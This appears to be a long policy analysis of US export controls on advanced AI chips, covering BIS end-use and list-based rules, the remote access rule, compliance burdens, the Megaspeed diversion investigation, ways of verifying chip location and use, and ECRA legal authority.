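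Separating civilian from military purposes is even harder, because an army and a bank can use the same model. A developer may have no military customer during training but find one a year later, when the model is finished and can be copied in minutes.

In its 2022 rule, BIS said that China's policy of joining civilian and military research makes it harder to tell which items are for restricted uses, and that this weakens controls that depend on knowing the purpose. It therefore restricted Americans' support for advanced chipmaking in China even when those Americans cannot determine the precise end use. BIS moved from the purpose of the chips to the technical level of the factory because the factory's level was easier to establish.

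BIS has also tried to control the trained model itself. In January 2025, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the list. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. This control also needed a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, about 30 times what DeepSeek used to train V3. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule removed this control.

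### When each kind of control ages better

End-use controls stay relevant longest when they cover an activity that outsiders can recognize and that can be defined without a numerical threshold. The weapons rules are the clearest example. They are much older than large language models, yet in May 2025 BIS could apply them to AI training through a policy statement, without amending them. They should still make sense long after the H100 is obsolete. Their weakness is that the seller has to know about the weapons program, and newer chips don't change how difficult that is.

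For large-scale AI work in general, nobody has found precise wording that doesn't use numbers, so the practical choice is between limiting each chip and limiting the whole system. A system limit is better when buyers can make up for weak chips by linking more of them, as the H20 orders showed. It should count performance in the number formats that AI uses, include chips below the list's thresholds, and combine sites according to how they work together. The supercomputer rule meets only the second requirement, and the remote access rule meets the first and third.

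A chip limit is the better choice when civilian and dangerous uses look the same from outside and the government mainly wants to preserve a lead. More efficient methods help both sides, and the side with better chips stays ahead. A chip limit works only while China cannot make enough good chips itself. If Huawei overcame its production problems, Chinese developers could do without American chips, and neither kind of control would stop them.

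Whichever system limit BIS chooses will need frequent revision. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, BIS would have to cut the 12,000,000 limit to 6,000,000 by July 2027 to keep the same models out of reach. A single rack of Rubin chips would then exceed the limit.

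## Unclear terms, compliance costs and refused sales

Each time BIS revises a control, sellers have to work out what the new wording requires. This is little trouble when only a number changes, but much more when the rule uses terms that describe customers and their activities. In 2024 the chip industry's main US trade body sent BIS long lists of such terms.

### Words that sellers find hard to apply

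The license requirement of November 2023 depends on where a company is "headquartered". In January, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) asked whether BIS meant a simple test, such as the place of incorporation, or a broader one that weighs several links to a country. Suppose a company incorporated in the Cayman Islands has its executives in Singapore and most of its engineers in Shenzhen. It would not count as Chinese under the first test, but it might under the second.

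In April, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) complained that BIS had still not dealt with several of its questions, and it added some practical ones. It asked whether a seller could rely on a customer's website or needed a signed certificate from every party to the sale. Because a company can move its headquarters without telling its suppliers, the association also asked how often a seller had to check again and whether BIS would make allowances for honest mistakes. It asked for a test that sellers could apply using public information.

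Other questions came from the way companies sell chips. A temporary BIS license let companies send controlled chips to certain countries for steps such as assembly and testing, and one of its terms was the chips' "ultimate end use". A chip company often sells to a server manufacturer, which sells the servers to distributors, which sell them to their own customers. When the chip company makes its first shipment, it may be three sales away from the final user, and the distributor may not have found that user yet. The association asked what BIS expected of a seller in this position.

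It also asked BIS to confirm that moving a chip to a warehouse or repair shop in the same country was not a new "end use" that needed new permission. The answer matters more now because the remote access rule requires a license for some changes of use long after the original sale.

The association's proposed definition of "datacenter" would have included a minimum computing capacity, much like the definition of a supercomputer. BIS set a similar limit of 12,000,000 TPP in November 2026. But the association also wanted the definition to separate shared facilities that train models from smaller systems that run them, and that distinction has become harder to make as developers do more of their work by running models.

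The most general dispute was over the word "avoid". The EAR bans transactions made with intent to evade a license requirement, and the association said that BIS had historically applied this ban to deceptive or otherwise illegitimate conduct. The association thought that BIS's replies to some public comments in April 2024 could extend the ban to honest planning to stay outside a rule. It asked BIS to withdraw the remarks or propose a definition of evasion with examples. Whether such planning counts as evasion would matter to an operator that follows Morrison Foerster's suggestion and considers separating its Chinese customers' computing power from everyone else's.

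The association represents companies that want to sell more chips, and some of its requests would have narrowed the rules as well as clarifying them. For example, it asked for an exemption for chips sold through mass-market channels. In 2025 it complained that the AI Diffusion Rule covered mainstream products, a complaint that clearer wording would not have resolved. But even a seller that fully supports the controls would need answers to the association's questions about headquarters and distributors.

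### What BIS answered

BIS settled some points in December 2023, when it published answers to frequently asked questions, and it issued corrections and clarifications the following April. Chipmaking companies had asked whether one of the 2023 controls applied to certain upgrades carried out in China on equipment made by US and allied firms. BIS replied that it did not aim to restrict these upgrades and that a temporary license covered them. The Semiconductor Industry Association still asked for an exemption in the regulation itself, which would not depend on a temporary license or an answer posted on a website.

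In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded to public requests for more procedures by issuing *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which was meant to help foundries and chip packagers comply.

Companies that sell to data centers have less guidance. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects them to identify even a customer's indirect Chinese owners. "Indirect" could cover a Chinese fund that owns 3% of a customer's shareholder. The license requirement depends on where the customer's "ultimate parent" is located, so a seller that finds such a stake still has to decide whether it affects that location.

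The timing makes this worse, because companies had to comply with both the October 2023 rule and the remote access rule before BIS had read their comments. The comment period on the remote access rule ends only 29 days before the February 2027 deadline for data centers that already serve large Chinese customers, so BIS has little time to publish answers that could help them. In January 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to publish its rules as proposals first whenever possible. That would give sellers time to raise problems, but also give Chinese buyers time to stockpile, as Huawei did with memory chips.

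### A published requirement that companies disputed

The May 2026 guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries shows that firms can also disagree about a requirement that BIS has already published. The chips it covers are on the list, with numerical limits, but companies doubted whether the requirement was still in force.

In November 2023, BIS introduced the requirement in section 744.23 of the EAR, one of the end-use and end-user controls. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved the requirement for certain chips to section 742.6, which contains list-based requirements (Holland & Knight, 2026). Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

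A company that wanted to sell H100s to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore that summer would have found the requirement in text from a rule BIS had promised not to enforce. It could conclude that the requirement had lapsed with the rest of the rule, or that BIS had given up only the rule's new parts and the requirement, which was older, still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the announcement as covering the rule's "new compliance requirements", which supports the second reading, but also reports "industry confusion".

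The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed the second reading on 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement. In its guidance, the bureau described this as clarifying a requirement that had applied since 2023. If so, any seller that had relied on the first reading had been breaking the law and taking business from more careful competitors.

This suggests that a published list doesn't always make it clear to sellers whether they need a license. It is weaker evidence that lists are as unclear as end-use controls, because the dispute was about who the buyer was. Nobody seems to have doubted that selling an H100 to a company in Beijing needed a license. One answer from BIS could also resolve the whole problem for every seller, but BIS can't settle questions about each data center's tenants with a single answer.

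### The work of checking customers

A company needs to classify a chip only once unless BIS amends the control list entry, but it has to investigate each customer separately, and again when the customer's owners, tenants or plans change.

Suppose a server maker sells five models to 200 data center operators. (All figures here are invented.) Classifying each model takes 10 hours, so classifying all five takes 50. For each operator, the company spends two hours checking the owners and four checking the tenants and what they do with the chips. Checking all 200 operators takes 1,200 hours, and the company may have to repeat much of that work before the next round of orders.

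The remote access rule adds 800 of the 1,200 hours. The company spends the other 400 finding each buyer's ultimate parent, which it already had to do under the November 2023 requirement.

The rule's summaries leave unclear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together, and the operator's work depends heavily on the answer. Suppose an operator has 500 tenants, and only three rent more than 757 H100s. If the limit applies to each customer, the operator can concentrate on those three after checking that no group of smaller tenants belongs to the same parent. If the limit applies to the total, every tenant with a Chinese parent counts, even one that rents eight chips, so the operator needs to know who owns all 500. BIS could remove most of this work by stating in one sentence that the limit applies to each customer.

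Lists can create repeated work too. The 2023 rule required sellers to notify BIS before each sale of certain slower chips to China, and BIS considered the quantity in its review. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that customers usually order a few samples before deciding on a larger order. It asked whether sellers should report six months or two years of expected shipments, and suggested that BIS review the chip and the customer once instead of requiring repeated notices.

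A license for a listed chip can also come with conditions that take continuing work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 policy on sales to China required screening of remote users and limited total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what US customers received for use in the United States. An applicant therefore needs sales records and a customer's cooperation as well as a data sheet.

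BIS's paperwork estimates capture little of this. In its rules in recent years, BIS has estimated that submitting a license application takes about half an hour. That may be enough to fill in the form, but not to trace a joint venture's shareholders or find out which of a data center's tenants are training models. The estimate also leaves out sellers that investigate a customer and conclude that they don't need a license, since they never apply.

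### When a seller refuses a lawful sale

A seller that cannot settle its doubts may refuse a sale even if it thinks the sale is probably legal. In the simplest model, it refuses when the chance of a violation times the penalty exceeds the profit.

ECRA, enacted in 2018, set the maximum civil penalty for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed sum to $374,474 by 2025, so for any sale above about $200,000 the maximum is twice the value.

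Suppose a server maker earns a 10% profit, or $2 million, on a $20 million sale, and the maximum penalty for a violation is $40 million. (All the figures except the penalty are invented.) The seller breaks even if the chance of a violation is 5%. At 2%, the expected penalty is $0.8 million and the sale is worth making, but at 8% it is $3.2 million and the seller refuses.

On this basis the size of the sale makes no difference, because the penalty is proportional to the profit. But some costs are about the same for any sale. Suppose the seller spends $50,000 checking each customer, and a violation would cost it another $10 million in legal fees and lost business. The table includes these amounts in the expected cost of three sales.

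| Value of sale | Profit | Expected cost at a 2% chance | At 4% | At 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.1 million | $0.29 million: refuse | $0.53 million: refuse | $1.01 million: refuse |
| $20 million | $2 million | $1.05 million: sell | $2.05 million: refuse | $4.05 million: refuse |
| $200 million | $20 million | $8.25 million: sell | $16.45 million: sell | $32.85 million: refuse |

At a 4% chance of a violation, only the largest sale goes ahead. The seller refuses the smallest customer even at 2%, but a buyer with $1 million to spend on AI servers is rarely the kind that worries BIS. If refusals follow this pattern, they mostly affect the customers that matter least to the policy.

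Vague wording leads sellers to refuse more sales because they have to assume a higher chance of a violation. Suppose a data center has one Chinese tenant with 300 H100s and several small tenants whose ownership is unclear. If the limit clearly applied to each customer separately, the seller could put the chance of a violation near zero. If it might apply to all of them combined, the seller can't rule out a violation, even though the tenants are doing the same thing.

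Large penalties have a similar effect. If the maximum penalty were the value of the sale instead of twice that, the expected cost of the $20 million sale at a 4% chance would fall from $2.05 million to $1.25 million, and the seller would go ahead. But a smaller penalty would also make sellers more willing to risk selling to customers that really are breaking the rules. Clearer wording has little or none of this drawback, because it lowers the risk mainly for lawful sales.

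A seller's willingness to take the risk also depends on its profit margin. A chip designer that earns 50% on the same $20 million sale makes $10 million and would accept even the 8% risk. A reseller that earns 3% makes $0.6 million and would refuse the sale at a 2% risk. The designer may therefore want to serve a market that its distributors have already left.

The model leaves out several things. Sellers should be bolder because BIS can settle for less than the maximum penalty and because an honest seller with no "knowledge" has not broken an end-use control. But a person who willfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years, and no profit to the company makes up for that. The employee who approves sales also has a personal reason to be careful, because the company will blame that employee for a violation but may never find out that a sale it refused would have been legal.

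A seller in doubt can also apply for a license instead of refusing the sale. This delays the sale, and the seller may have little idea how BIS will respond. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that companies learn which products BIS will approve only through rumors and market research, and asked for a public register of licenses by product category. It also wanted BIS to license comparable products faster once one competitor had received approval. The remote access rule is so new that a seller has no past decisions to go by.

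### Evidence from earlier controls

The best statistical evidence on suppliers' behavior comes from controls on named Chinese companies, such as those on the Entity List. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Crosignani, Han and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere, found that after a US supplier's Chinese customer came under export controls, the supplier became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not target. The affected suppliers lost a combined $130 billion or so in market value, and their profitability, employment and bank borrowing fell. The study found no sign that suppliers made up for this by moving their supply chains to the United States or friendly countries.

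The refusal model predicts that a supplier will drop customers it can still legally supply, but there are other explanations for losing them. The supplier may expect BIS to restrict its remaining Chinese customers next. Those customers may also leave because they no longer trust an American supplier to keep delivering.

Vague wording cannot be the whole cause either, because a name on a published list is about as clear as a customer-based control gets. If suppliers pull back from a whole country after BIS names a few companies, better definitions in the remote access rule would probably not stop them from doing the same. The study also did not compare these controls with technical limits such as 3A090, so it cannot show which kind causes more refusals.

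The Semiconductor Industry Association describes a similar reaction among buyers. It says foreign customers not directly affected by the rules have been choosing non-American parts because they fear delays from US controls they cannot fully understand. It also says the controls have had a "chilling effect" on sales of uncontrolled products. The association gave no count of such customers, and it has an obvious interest in the argument. The claim is more believable for ordinary components, which have many suppliers, than for the fastest AI chips, which have few.

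The association also pointed out that other governments had copied parts of the US list without adopting similar end-use and end-user controls. Where this is still true, a foreign competitor can skip much of the investigation and may win the customer that an American seller turned away. The American company then loses a sale, and the customer still gets a similar product.

### After the remote access rule

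A week after the remote access rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers including Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. According to Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026), the manufacturers told customers that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, and it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. A cloud executive said the rule was "causing sheer chaos in the region", that it had come without guidance, and that no one knew how to apply for a license.

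On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis cited a Korean report of the same halt. They added that data center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Banks had reportedly put loans for related projects on hold. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to the summary by AIAIAI.FYI.

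Several of the reactions in these reports are what the law requires or what BIS intended, although the reports are often taken as signs of overcompliance. The November rule created a list-based license requirement for five countries, including these four. A server maker that ships AI chips to a Malaysian-owned data center without a license would now break the law, even if it knew the customer well. Most of the halt may therefore have little to do with tenants or with the 12,000,000 limit.

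| Reaction | Did BIS mean to stop it? | Is it overcompliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping shipments to local operators in the four countries until BIS grants a license | It meant to review these sales first | No |
| Stopping shipments to US-owned data centers there | No, if the seller files the required reports | Yes |
| Ending service to Chinese customers above the limit | Yes, unless BIS grants a license | No |
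| Ending service to Chinese customers whose combined use is below the limit | No | Yes |
| Holding back loans for new data centers | No, the rule does not cover ordinary loans | A lender's version of it, if the project could lawfully go ahead |

It is unclear from the published accounts whether the halt included US-owned data centers, so it is hard to tell how much lawful business it stopped. The banks had reason to hold back loans even if they didn't fear a penalty. A bank that lends money for a data center depends on the project getting its chips and tenants, and the rule puts both in doubt.

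Morrison Foerster notes that the new requirement also applies to transfers within each of the five countries. A Malaysian operator that loses its Chinese tenants may therefore need a license to sell the unused chips to another Malaysian company. A sale to an American-owned buyer could be exempt, so American companies may be able to buy chips there at a discount.

The $12.58 billion total probably mixes all these cases. It includes both delayed and cancelled business, and the delayed part could return within months if BIS approves the licenses. It also includes business that companies cancelled after 19 November for other reasons. Even so, the total is larger than the $8.0 billion in H20 sales that Nvidia expected to lose in 2025, though that loss covers one quarter and a cloud contract may run for several years. Nanos and colleagues also give a figure of about $11 billion, which seems to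 be the value of suspected AI chip shipments in public trade statistics, many of them into China, rather than sales that the rule prevented.

Other events could explain part of the reaction. On 25 November, the day before the Financial Times report, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, which had leased Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, to the Entity List. The Justice Department was already investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had returned to his job two days before the listing and was about to answer questions from Congress. Inquisitr reports that it was not known whether the halt was connected to Megaspeed's listing. A company under this much scrutiny might have stopped shipments for a few weeks even if BIS had written a clear rule.

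The halt also left out Brazil, the fifth country with a new license requirement, so the legal change alone does not explain it. Nvidia may sell less in Brazil, but it may also have been reacting to the risk of Chinese access in Southeast Asia, where demand from Chinese technology companies had driven a boom in data center construction.

BIS should soon have better evidence of refused sales than anyone outside the government. Sellers must file reports to use the exemption for US-owned buyers, so the agency can see how many servers those buyers receive in each of the five countries. If deliveries to those buyers fall sharply while their orders do not, sellers are refusing sales that the rule allows.

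## Whether anyone can check how chips are used after delivery

A customs officer can check a chip's model number before export, and the chip's TPP will be the same five years later, but its use can change in minutes. A data center operator can open an account for a new tenant without moving any equipment, and perhaps only the two of them will know. The main practical objection to end-use controls is that BIS can write a rule about tenants but has no easy way to see who they are.

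List-based controls also depend on what happens after delivery. BIS lets sellers ship H100s to Japan without a license because it assumes the chips will stay there, and no inspection at a US port can confirm that. The investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, involves both problems.

### The Megaspeed case

The Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed and other companies funnelled Nvidia's best chips into China, according to *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Megaspeed is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to chips, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). Sending the chips to China without a license was already illegal, but US rules allowed most remote rentals until November 2026.

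The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing signs of possible diversion, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

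The most detailed public evidence comes from internal records that Reuters reviewed, described in AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The records cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth US$13.3 billion. The total also includes deposits and loans, so it is not the value of chips delivered, as The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains.

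Some of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. One is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, under an agreement to supply computing power from data centers abroad. The systems cost about $3.45 million each, so they were probably full racks of 72 chips, or 31,680 chips in total. If those were B200s, their combined TPP was about 1.1 billion, roughly 95 times the limit in the remote access rule.

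Investigators rarely see this much of a company's paperwork, yet Reuters found nothing in the records that identified the end users or showed whether Chinese companies had used the chips remotely. It also found no evidence that any hardware had reached China.

Nobody has publicly proved that Megaspeed broke US export law. The company denies wrongdoing, and no one had reported charges against it or Nvidia by 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). On 6 December, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the investigation was still under way. He said Nvidia was not a target and he had no evidence of a crime by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, but added that prosecutors would reassess if they learned more (Ma, *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'*, 2026).

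In a rule filed on 23 November, BIS added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they are or will become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule does not state that any diversion took place. Sellers now need a license to send these companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will normally refuse. Alibaba disputes Apex's listing and says it never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

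### When investigators depend on the seller

BIS needed Nvidia's sales records to trace Megaspeed's chips, so Nvidia's conduct affects how well the government can enforce the rules. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, whom some US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the links, and Reuters could not verify them. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November, as Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. Nvidia is still investigating whether the relationship led to any violation of US law, and has delayed its quarterly filing.

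How the case moved between departments is also disputed. The New York Times reported that Nvidia's general counsel emailed the Commerce agents in August 2025, saying that a senior department official had allowed the company to contact them. The agents declined to meet, and the Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work. Some officials thought the contact could taint the case, according to the summary in Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (2026). The departments' joint statement mentions neither the emails nor a pause.

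House Democrats asked Commerce for records of these events by 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The Justice Department has also subpoenaed Nvidia, though a source cited in *DOJ serves Nvidia subpoenas related to alleged Chinese spy's data center company* (McGreevy, Gibson and Spunt, 2026) said Nvidia was not the target. Nvidia says it is cooperating with Congress and that its policy is to follow the export rules.

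### What customers and company registers reveal

The easiest way for a seller to learn how a customer will use the chips is to require a signed statement of where they will go and who will use them. An honest customer's answers may reveal a problem that it had not recognized. If a customer lies, prosecutors can charge it with making a false statement.

The statement does little to stop a customer who is willing to lie. Blanche said brokers had lied and falsified records to get servers into China. Such lies can be hard to prove. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role at Megaspeed, and investigations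 into the company and six other people continue.

Ownership records are more useful when a Chinese company deals through a subsidiary. Anyone who finds that Alibaba owns Apex knows that Apex counts as a D:5 customer under the remote access rule. Megaspeed also bought equipment from Aivres, a California server maker with ownership ties to Inspur. The US government blacklisted Inspur, a Chinese company, in 2023. Nvidia now says it is completing its checks on Aivres and does not plan to sell to Aivres.

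However, the person who controls a company may not be its registered owner, and a register does not list a data center's tenants. A Malaysian operator with no Chinese shareholders could rent all its chips to a developer in Shanghai, and a check of the operator's owners would not reveal it.

### What an inspector can see

In an end-use check, BIS agents visit a foreign buyer to see whether it still has the goods and is using them as promised. At a data center, they can compare the servers' serial numbers with the seller's records.

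The agents do not have to check every server. Suppose an operator has secretly sent 10% of its servers to China, and the agents pick 20 serial numbers at random and ask to see those machines. The chance that all 20 are present is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the agents have about an 88% chance of finding that a server is missing. If only 1% of the servers are gone, that chance falls to about 18%. A short visit can therefore detect large-scale smuggling quite reliably, as long as the agents choose the numbers and the operator gets little warning. Reading the serial number from the chip electronically is also safer than relying on a label, because an operator can move a label to another machine.

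A visit tells agents much less about who rents the servers. Every server can be in the right place while a company in Beijing uses all of them. To find out who is using them, agents would have to inspect the operator's contracts and computer logs, which takes more time and cooperation. The joint statement does not include what agents found at Megaspeed in June 2025. A year and a half later, the criminal investigation was still open.

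BIS also has few people for this work. In fiscal year 2023, it had fewer than 600 employees and only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad. It carried out about 1,500 end-use checks worldwide that year, across all the kinds of products it controls. Congress has since increased its budget, so these figures may understate what it can do now.

Checking only the largest data centers would be more manageable. If Southeast Asia had 100 sites big enough to matter, BIS could visit each one once a year with about 7% of the number of end-use checks it made in 2023. It could not check every small reseller in the region this way, and it would still need other governments to let its agents in, as Singapore did.

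### What the operator's records show

A cloud operator usually knows which account used which chips and for how long, because it needs these records for billing. Anyone with access to them can calculate how much computing power each customer had. In the Osaka example, a bill for 800 H100s would be enough to show that the Shanghai developer was over the limit.

The records contain less information about what the customer used the chips for. A customer that rents whole servers can run its own software and encrypt its data, so the operator may see little more than electricity use and network traffic. Training tends to produce steady, heavy traffic between chips, while the load from running a finished model for the public often rises and falls with the number of users. An operator can sometimes tell these two uses apart, but training a recommender system may look much like training a language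 model.

That is a problem for the exemption for commercial recommender systems. EconoTimes reports that companies must meet reporting and due-diligence conditions to use it. The reports should give BIS something to check, but much of the information will come from the customer that wants the exemption.

An operator's records also stop at its direct customer. The Megaspeed files include about $300 million in cloud agreements between the company's Singaporean and Malaysian subsidiaries. An auditor who saw only the Malaysian subsidiary's books would find a customer in Singapore. To learn who ultimately used the chips, the auditor would need the Singaporean subsidiary's records, and then perhaps those of its customers.

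BIS can make access to these records a condition of a license. An operator that wants more chips next year has a good reason to accept regular audits by an outside firm. This works only for operators that apply for a license. US investigators can subpoena a company like Nvidia, but they generally need another government's help to get records from a foreign operator that refuses.

### Checking a chip's location

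A chip can also help prove where it is. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip for signing messages. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes.

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, since that time covers the trip in both directions (200 × 10 ÷ 2). Even Hainan, in the far south of China, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not in mainland China.

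A slow answer is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because a busy network can delay a message even from the next building. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip so that it doesn't answer. BIS would then know which chips had stopped answering, but it would still have to send someone to look, because some would be broken, in storage or on private networks.

The method also depends on customers taking part. Nvidia announced software in December 2025 that could help customers verify the location of their chips, but made it optional. A company that plans to move its chips to China would presumably not install it. If BIS required location checks, it could use the results to choose which operators its few inspectors should visit first.

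Location checks cannot detect forbidden rentals, because the rented chips stay where their owner said they would be. A server in Malaysia will pass even if a developer in Shanghai uses it remotely all day.

### How many restricted chips have reached China

Lists do not appear easy to enforce, even though officials can identify a chip at the border. SemiAnalysis estimates that the restricted chips that have reached China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 11,500 racks, or 830,000 chips.

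The estimate is hard to reconcile with the trade data. At the price in the Apex order, 11,500 racks would cost about $40 billion. SemiAnalysis cites roughly $11 billion of suspected shipments, not all of which went to China. That amount would pay for only about 3,200 racks, which need roughly 0.4 gigawatts. Most of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate must rest on other evidence, unless the declared values were far too low.

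Trade statistics are a rough guide. Customs categories are broad and do not identify the chips inside a server, and smugglers can mislabel shipments. Some chips also enter China legally. A headline in EconoTimes put US approvals at more than 879,000 AI chips for China. These may not all have been delivered, but any estimate of the illegal trade based on the total number of chips in China has to subtract the licensed ones.

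An earlier estimate, by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the think tank CNAS in 2025, put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. They had to work from reported cases and other partial evidence.

Criminal cases provide firmer evidence, but only about the smugglers investigators found. The departments' joint statement lists 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, with allegations involving billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. The illegal trade is large even if the true total is well below SemiAnalysis's estimate.

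Smugglers can evade list-based controls without hiding a chip's performance. They can ship an H100 under its real name to a country where it needs no license, then send it on to China. US customs may inspect the first shipment and find nothing wrong.

### Which kind of control would gain more

Better verification would help both kinds of control, but different methods help with different violations.

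| Method | Could it reveal chips sent to China? | Could it reveal a forbidden rental? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer statements | Rarely, if the buyer lies | Rarely, if the operator or tenant lies |
| Ownership records | They can reveal a Chinese buyer, but not a later resale | They can reveal a Chinese tenant that rents directly |
| Site visits | Yes, if many chips are missing | Only if inspectors also see the operator's records |
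| Usage records | Sometimes, if chips have no recorded use | Yes for the amount of computing, less often for the purpose |
| Location checks | Yes, if the chip answers or its silence leads to a visit | No |

Random visits and location checks need the least cooperation, but they mostly help enforce limits on where chips can go, and those limits are usually list-based. To enforce an end-use control, BIS needs continuing access to private records in other countries, which is harder to get, as critics of these controls rightly argue.

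Their argument is weaker if they conclude that such controls are not worth enforcing. Late discovery of a violation is much more useful for rented chips than for smuggled ones. If BIS discovers after one year that a Chinese company is renting a chip in Malaysia, and the chip has a useful life of five years, the operator can close the account and prevent the other four years of use. If the chip was smuggled into China instead, BIS can punish the smuggler but probably cannot get the chip back.

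Large data centers are also easier to find than smugglers. They need buildings, power and a steady supply of new chips, so their owners have a lot to lose if BIS cuts them off, whereas a broker can close one company and open another.

Audits would help enforce the remote access rule more than the older controls on military uses, because an auditor can check the rule's numerical limit from invoices. Audits would also make it harder for large operators and their suppliers to claim they did not know how chips were being used, and a seller's liability under an end-use control usually depends on what it knew.

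If BIS improved only its location checks, some Chinese companies that now buy smuggled chips would probably rent chips abroad instead, while auditing only rentals would make smuggling more attractive. Megaspeed's Blackwell systems could have served a Chinese customer through either smuggling or rental, so BIS would need to know both where they were and who was using them.

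## Legal authority, fair notice and review

The Osaka operator could challenge the remote access rule in court. Its lawyers might argue that Congress never gave BIS power over computer rentals, that the rule is too unclear to follow, or that nobody outside the government can test BIS's reasons for it. Critics who call end-use controls legally weak often treat these as a single argument. Only the first is specific to end-use controls, and it applies mainly to rentals. A list can also give sellers too little notice, and courts have just as little power to review BIS's reasons for a list entry.

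### What ECRA authorizes

ECRA covers end uses as explicitly as it covers products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which extends the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027, cites a power in section 1754 to list end uses that threaten US security and foreign policy, and to restrict exports for those uses. The power to list products is in the same subsection. For nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles, ECRA goes further and requires the government to demand licenses even for items it does not otherwise control, so BIS could not abolish those catch-alls.

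One part of ECRA sets stricter requirements for list-based controls. Before BIS controls an "emerging" or "foundational" technology under section 1758, officials must consider how far other countries have developed it, how a control would affect American research, and whether the control would work. They must also take public comments. BIS added AI chips to the list in 2022 under its general powers, so it did not have to take these steps. Cremean treats such economic factors as a restraint on future AI controls, but notes that Congress deliberately drafted ECRA broadly to leave agencies room to interpret it.

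The main doubt about legal authority concerns remote use. Section 1753 gives the government power over the export and reexport of items and their transfer within a foreign country, and over US persons whose activities support weapons programs or certain foreign military and intelligence services. Suppose the Osaka operator rents chips to the Shanghai developer for its translation app. The operator is not a US person and the app has nothing to do with weapons, so BIS has to rely on its power over items, even though the chips have not moved.

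### The cloud opinions of 2009 and 2014

In October 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether renting out computing power over a network was subject to the Export Administration Regulations. BIS replied in January 2009 that it was not, because the provider does not ship or transmit any item to the user. The provider generally does not become an exporter when a customer abroad exports the results of their computing, and it does not have to ask about the customer's nationality.

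In the same opinion, BIS warned that the rules on US persons still applied to a cloud company that knew its service would directly help with missiles or with chemical or biological weapons. BIS also addressed a license exception for exporting computers, which barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the machines in person or remotely. It said this condition still applied if the buyer used the computer to provide a cloud service, even though the service itself was outside the EAR.

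BIS then exempted cloud services that moved each job among many machines, since nobody could tell which computer a given user was on. But it had already accepted that it could restrict remote use through the conditions it placed on exporting the hardware. The November rule works similarly. The reason for the exemption is also weaker now, because an operator that rents out whole servers of AI chips usually knows which customer has which servers.

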